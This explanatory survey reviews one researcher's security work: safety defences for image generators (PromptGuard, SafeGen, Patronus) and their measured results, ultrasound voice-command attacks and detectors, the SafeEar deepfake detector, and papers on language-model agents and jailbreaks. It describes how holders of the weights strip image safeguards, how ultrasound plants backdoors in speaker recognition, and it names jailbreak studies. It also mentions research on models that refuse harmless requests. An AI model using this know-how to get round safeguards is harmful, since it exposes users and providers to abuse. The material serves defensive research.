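The error here is the difference between the noise the U-Net predicts and the noise actually added. Reducing the loss makes the model better at producing the safe picture and worse at producing the unsafe one. A larger λ puts more weight on avoiding the unsafe picture. Training on harmless prompts uses an ordinary loss, so that the token learns not to alter the images they produce.

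The team trained one token each for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content, and they append all four to every prompt. They can add a category later without retraining the other tokens, as they showed with self-harm. The categories overlap unexpectedly. The sexual token alone reduced violent images to 15 percent, while the violence token reduced them only to 22 percent.

With all four tokens, 1.50 percent of images from explicit prompts were unsafe, compared with 71.17 percent for the unprotected model. The figures were 5.17 percent for violent prompts, 4.50 percent for disturbing ones and 12.17 percent for political ones. The average across the four categories was 5.84 percent. PromptGuard let through none of the SneakyPrompt-N attacks and 5.53 percent of the MMA-Diffusion attacks. Jing and colleagues' tests of PromptGuard gave similar results, with 1.99 percent on explicit prompts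 and an average of 6.22 percent.

PromptGuard took 1.39 seconds per image, a negligible increase over the unprotected model's 1.38. SafeGen took 1.41 seconds and SLD about seven.

Training is less predictable. In tests of the sexual token alone, the unsafe rate was 12 percent at λ = 0.4, 30.5 percent at 0.5 and 3.5 percent at 0.7, so anyone training a new token would have to test several settings. Yuan and colleagues did not run a large human study because they wanted to avoid exposing people to the images. Their safety figures therefore depend on two automatic judges.

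Jing and colleagues object that PromptGuard applies the same strength to every prompt, including harmless ones. Their own method estimates how unsafe a prompt is and scales the learned token to match. It scored 26.30 on harmless prompts, against 25.75 for PromptGuard and 26.56 for the unprotected model. But the estimate gives attackers a new target, and when the researchers attacked it directly, the unsafe rate rose from 6.25 to 11 percent.

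### Newer image models

All the SafeGen results above come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that researchers still use as a standard test bed. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports that detected body parts fell from 646 to 15 across all 4,703 I2P prompts, and gives totals of 18 to 23 for other recent methods, all on this model.

PromptGuard's tokens work almost unchanged on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the same text encoder. The method is weaker on larger models. Yuan and colleagues trained new tokens for Stable Diffusion XL, and the best setting reduced unsafe images from 51 to 23.5 percent. On DeepFloyd IF, which generates pixels directly and uses a different text encoder, the best setting reduced them from 45 to 21.5 percent. *SafeGuider* did better on the newer FLUX.1, where its prompt-checking method cut the success rate of I2P attacks from 64.55 to 6.44 percent.

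SafeGen would need redesigning for a model like FLUX.1, which processes text and image tokens together in the same attention layers and so has no separate self-attention layers to edit.

### What someone holding the weights can do

The three defences assume different adversaries:

| Defence | What it changes | Intended adversary | What someone with the weights can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen | The U-Net's self-attention layers | Someone who can submit any prompt | Undo the edit with brief fine-tuning |
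| PromptGuard | The prompt, by adding learned tokens | Someone using a service that the provider controls | Leave the tokens off |
| Patronus | The decoder and the U-Net | Someone who can retrain the model | Fine-tune for longer and with more data |

PromptGuard protects least against someone who has the model's weights, because it leaves the image generator unchanged. Chen and colleagues say a simple change to the code is enough for a user to remove other methods that leave the weights unchanged, so these methods may not suit open models. PromptGuard's speed and realistic images are advantages for a company that keeps the model on its own servers.

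SafeGen would stop a casual user who downloads the protected model and types in prompts, but not someone who knows how to fine-tune.

Patronus is the only one of the three designed for open release, but it helps only if a developer applies it before a new model's first release and keeps the unprotected weights private. Anyone can already download the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, so an attacker does not need to break the protected version.

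## Li's research on voice systems, language models and agents

Much of Li's earlier research on voice assistants deals with inaudible commands, which an attacker plays as ultrasound to control a phone or smart speaker.

### Why a microphone registers ultrasound

People hear frequencies up to about 20 kHz, but microphones respond to higher ones too. A microphone's output is only roughly proportional to the air pressure, which distorts the signal. When ultrasound grows louder and softer in the pattern of a voice, this distortion creates a copy of that voice at ordinary speech frequencies. A filter in the device then removes the ultrasound and keeps the copy, so the speech recogniser receives something very close to a spoken command.

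When Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2021) proposed a new kind of defence in *EarArray*, two kinds already existed. One looks for traces of the distortion in the recording, but a skilled attacker can remove them. The other cancels the attack by playing inverted ultrasound, which requires extra equipment and constant emission. According to *EarArray*, constant ultrasound can cause headaches and hearing loss and drives away pets.

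### EarArray: comparing several microphones

EarArray, on which Li was the third of five authors, compares the signals from several microphones on one device. Sound bends easily around an object that is small compared with its wavelength. A 500 Hz tone has a wavelength of about 69 cm, so it reaches all sides of a smart speaker 10 cm wide at similar strength. At 25 kHz the wavelength is about 1.4 cm, and the speaker casts an acoustic shadow. Microphones facing the attacker therefore receive a much stronger signal than those on the far side, and the voice recovered from the ultrasound differs in the same way.

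Air also absorbs high frequencies faster than low ones:

amplitude after a further distance Δd = amplitude × e^(−aΔd)

The coefficient a rises with frequency. Zhang and colleagues rely partly on this, but absorption over ten centimetres is slight even for ultrasound, so the shadow probably accounts for most of the attenuation.

The program keeps only the frequencies between 50 Hz and 2 kHz and measures the power at each microphone. It then calculates the gap between the strongest and weakest microphones, the standard deviation across all of them, and the correlation between the spectra of the two that differ most. A support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier, uses these three numbers to separate attacks from speech. One number might not be enough, because the ranges for audible tones and the attack signal overlapped slightly in a preliminary test at longer distances. The variance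 between microphones ran from 0.15 to 0.62 for the tones and from 0.57 to 1 for the attack signal.

Zhang and colleagues tested five commands, using a synthetic voice and recordings of 25 volunteers, and report 99 percent accuracy. Detection worked up to three metres away, where the attack itself was too weak to work. EarArray also estimates which of four directions the attack came from. It was right 97.89 percent of the time for one direction and every time for the other three.

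These results come from a cylinder that the team built, with one microphone on top and four around the side. They built it because commercial devices don't let outside software record from each microphone separately. The smart speakers in their survey have all their microphones on the flat top, where the shadow is probably weaker. Google Home also has only two microphones, and EarArray needs three. A manufacturer could add EarArray as software, but would have to measure the accuracy again on its own product.

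### NormDetect: learning from normal speech

*Learning Normality is Enough* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes NormDetect, a detector of inaudible voice commands that works on a wide range of existing devices without hardware changes. An inaudible command leaves a different pattern on each model of device, so a classifier trained on attacks against one phone may miss attacks against another. Because normal speech varies less, the team trained NormDetect on normal speech alone and had it treat anything else as suspicious. SafeGen works on images for a similar reason, since they vary less than prompts do.

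NormDetect converts a recording into a spectrum and compresses that into a short list of numbers. It then finds the stored standard patterns most similar to that list and rebuilds the spectrum from them. Normal speech changes little in this process, while an attack changes more because it is rebuilt to look more like normal speech. NormDetect marks the recording as an attack if the difference between the original and rebuilt spectra is large.

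NormDetect had an average equal error rate (EER) of 2.23 percent on 383,320 test samples from 24 devices. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where a detector rejects genuine inputs as often as it accepts attacks. At that threshold, NormDetect would block about one genuine command in 45, so a household that gives 20 commands a day would see a false alarm roughly every other day. Few households would tolerate that to stop an attack they may never face, so a manufacturer would probably choose a more lenient threshold, even though it would miss more attacks.

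Later researchers have gone back to hardware. *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) builds a structured material into the device's casing to block inaudible commands. The material also protects against commands sent by laser and audible sounds designed to mislead a recogniser. It needs no software, but someone has to fit it to each device, whereas a manufacturer could send out NormDetect as an update.

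Li has also studied attacks on voice systems. In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (2024), Li and colleagues showed that ultrasound played from as far as ten metres away can change a speech recogniser's output while the user is talking. *Enrollment-Stage Backdoor Attacks on Speaker Recognition Systems via Adversarial Ultrasound* (2024), which also has Li as first author, describes how ultrasound played while a user is registering can plant a backdoor in a system that identifies people by voice.

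### SafeEar: detecting fake speech without the words

A service that checks calls for deepfakes, meaning synthetic speech that imitates a real person, normally needs the full audio, so it could overhear business secrets or medical details. In *SafeEar*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) designed a detector that never receives the words. They reason that voice cloning imitates how a person sounds, so the evidence of forgery should be in the sound rather than the words.

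The separation happens on the user's phone. An encoder turns each 20 milliseconds of speech, called a frame, into a list of numbers. Eight quantisers then process the list in turn, each picking the nearest entry in its own codebook and passing on the remainder. For example, if a value is 7.36 and the first codebook contains whole numbers, the first quantiser picks 7 and passes on 0.36. If the next codebook contains tenths, the second quantiser picks 0.4 and passes on −0.04. Adding up all the chosen entries gives a close copy of the original list.

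SafeEar's training pushes the words into the first quantiser. The target comes from HuBERT, an existing speech model whose features mostly reflect what someone is saying. Training raises the following score:

agreement = average over frames of log σ(cos(WS, H))

S is the first quantiser's output for a frame, and H is HuBERT's description of the same frame. W is a learned matrix that makes the two comparable, cos measures how closely their directions match, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Because the first quantiser captures the words, the other seven should be left with timbre, pitch and rhythm. During training, a decoder also has to rebuild the original audio from all eight, so they must keep the fine detail where signs of forgery may lie.

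In use, the phone withholds the first quantiser's output, compresses the other seven, rearranges the frames within each second and sends the result to the detection service. The service uses a Transformer, a network built on self-attention, to classify the speech as genuine or fake. The team trained it partly on audio that had gone through telephone and internet codecs, because compression blurs the difference between real and fake speech.

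### How well SafeEar detects fakes

The table gives the EER in percent, and lower is better. The two ASVspoof sets are standard English benchmarks, and the 2021 set contains speech sent over telephone and internet channels. CVoiceFake is the SafeEar team's own dataset.

| Detector | Input | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2021 | CVoiceFake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawformer | Full audio | 1.05 | 8.72 | 1.28 |
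| AASIST | Full audio | 1.20 | 9.15 | 1.89 |
| Wav2Vec2 + Transformer | Speech features that include the words | 3.82 | 6.64 | 11.57 |
| SafeEar | Sound without the words | 3.10 | 7.22 | 2.02 |

The 2.02 percent in the abstract is SafeEar's best result. CVoiceFake is an easier test than ASVspoof 2019 in one respect. The team split it at random, so the detector was trained and tested on the same five forgery methods, whereas ASVspoof 2019 tests detectors on 13 methods that are absent from the training data.

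The Wav2Vec2 system is the fairest comparison for judging what SafeEar loses by ignoring the words, because the team gave both systems the same kind of Transformer detector. SafeEar did slightly better than Wav2Vec2 on ASVspoof 2019 and slightly worse on ASVspoof 2021. It did far better on CVoiceFake, but Li and colleagues suspect that heavy MP3 compression disrupted Wav2Vec2.

The loss is clearer against Rawformer, the best full-audio detector. When the team trained every detector on the same codec examples, Rawformer did better in all seven channel conditions, with an average EER of about 3.2 percent to SafeEar's 6.2. Li and colleagues call this gap slight, which seems an understatement, since SafeEar's error rate is almost twice as high. SafeEar appears to beat Rawformer in the ASVspoof 2021 table, but that table uses Rawformer's official score.

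CVoiceFake has about 1.25 million genuine and fake samples in English, Chinese, German, French and Italian, with a transcript for each. Tests on it show that the training languages affect a detector's accuracy even when the detector never receives the words. The detector trained on all five languages had an error rate of 2.02 percent. One trained only on English averaged 9.70 percent across the five and reached 15.92 percent on French, while one trained only on Chinese averaged 5.19 percent. The forgery methods date from 2021 or earlier, so a low error rate on CVoiceFake is weak evidence of how well a detector handles current voice cloning.

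The team has published its code. The journal version, *Critical Information Only* (2026), covers five datasets and adds reverberation to the training.

### Whether anyone can recover the words

The privacy tests use the word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. It can exceed 100 percent if a speech recogniser adds enough words. Li and colleagues tried three attacks, assuming a more capable eavesdropper at the detection service each time.

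The least informed eavesdropper collects SafeEar's output and the matching text, then trains a speech recogniser on 960 hours of it. Recognisers trained this way had a word error rate of 93.93 to 106.2 percent on English. When the team trained the same recognisers on the first quantiser's output, the rate was only 6.68 to 19.61 percent, so the first quantiser had captured most of the words, as the designers intended.

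A better-informed eavesdropper turns SafeEar's output back into audio and plays it to existing speech recognisers or to people. Five recognisers got almost every English word wrong. In a listening study, 68 participants had a word error rate of 98.31 percent for English and 99.75 percent for Chinese, compared with 24.45 and 11.32 percent for the original recordings.

The third eavesdropper also puts the frames back in order before rebuilding the audio. This helped very little, and the listeners' WER was still 96.37 percent for English and 98.92 percent for Chinese. According to the abstract, all WERs were above 93.93 percent, but one recogniser had a WER of 90.89 percent on Chinese. A transcript with that many errors is still useless.

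Li and colleagues also argue that an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing the right order of the frames, because the 50 frames in a second of speech can be arranged in 50! ways, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴. But by default their prototype reverses the frames within each second instead of shuffling them at random, and anyone who knows this can undo it immediately. The protection therefore depends on how well SafeEar removes the words, so the third attack is the most important.

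A determined eavesdropper would mount a stronger attack by putting the frames back in order and training a recogniser on them. The first eavesdropper trains a recogniser on SafeEar's output but leaves the frames scrambled, and the third restores the order but relies on human listeners and ready-made recognisers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot offer a strong mathematical guarantee, because SafeEar does not use cryptography.

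SafeEar also hides only what people say. The frames it sends still carry the speaker's timbre and pitch, which could help identify who is speaking. Li is a corresponding author of *The Person Behind the Sound* (2026), a later paper on a related risk. It is about inferring private attributes from audio with multimodal language models, which handle audio or images as well as text.

A simpler way to keep the spoken words private is to keep the audio on the device. In *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge*, Pascu, Oneata and colleagues (2026) built a detector that runs in a browser plug-in for journalists and fact-checkers. They report that it outperforms AASIST by 10 percent and runs 40 percent faster, whereas SafeEar takes more than twice as long as AASIST. The SafeEar team argues that a server can combine several large models and that its operator can update them quickly as forgeries change.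 That is a real advantage, but a user who can run a good detector locally has little reason to send even scrambled speech to someone else's server.

### Language models and agents

Li's more recent papers concern language models and agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as browsing the web. Li's role in them varies a good deal:

| Work | Published at | Subject | Li's role |
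|---|---|---|---|
| Legilimens | CCS 2024 | Content moderation for language-model services | Sixth of seven authors |
| AgentAuditor | NeurIPS 2025 | Evaluating the safety and security of agents | Corresponding author, fourth of eight |
| AudioTrust | ICLR 2026 | Testing the trustworthiness of language models that process audio | Corresponding author, listed last |
| WebCloak | IEEE S&P 2026 | Limiting the use of web agents to scrape websites | First author |

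Legilimens is more like a filter than like SafeGen, but users cannot delete it because it is meant for companies that run a language model as a service.

AgentAuditor aims to judge agents as well as human evaluators do. This is harder than looking for nudity in a picture, because each of an agent's actions can be harmless while the sequence does damage. AudioTrust combines Li's work on voice and language models, and its tests include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its rules. Unlike the other three, WebCloak protects the websites whose content an agent collects, rather than the agent's user or developer.

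Li was also fourth of six authors on *EnchTable* (2025), which deals with keeping language models safe after fine-tuning, as Patronus does for image generators.

Li's part in research on jailbreaks is small. DBLP's bibliography page for Li lists them as third of five authors on *POEX* (2024), which presents jailbreaks of AI systems that control robots, and seventh of eleven on *Inception* (2025), which is about image generators that remember earlier requests. They were also fourth of eight authors on a 2025 paper about jailbreaking multimodal language models. Li was eighth of twelve authors on *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025), a safeguard for models that process images and text, and is listed last on *Energy-Driven Steering* (2025), which deals with language models that refuse harmless requests.
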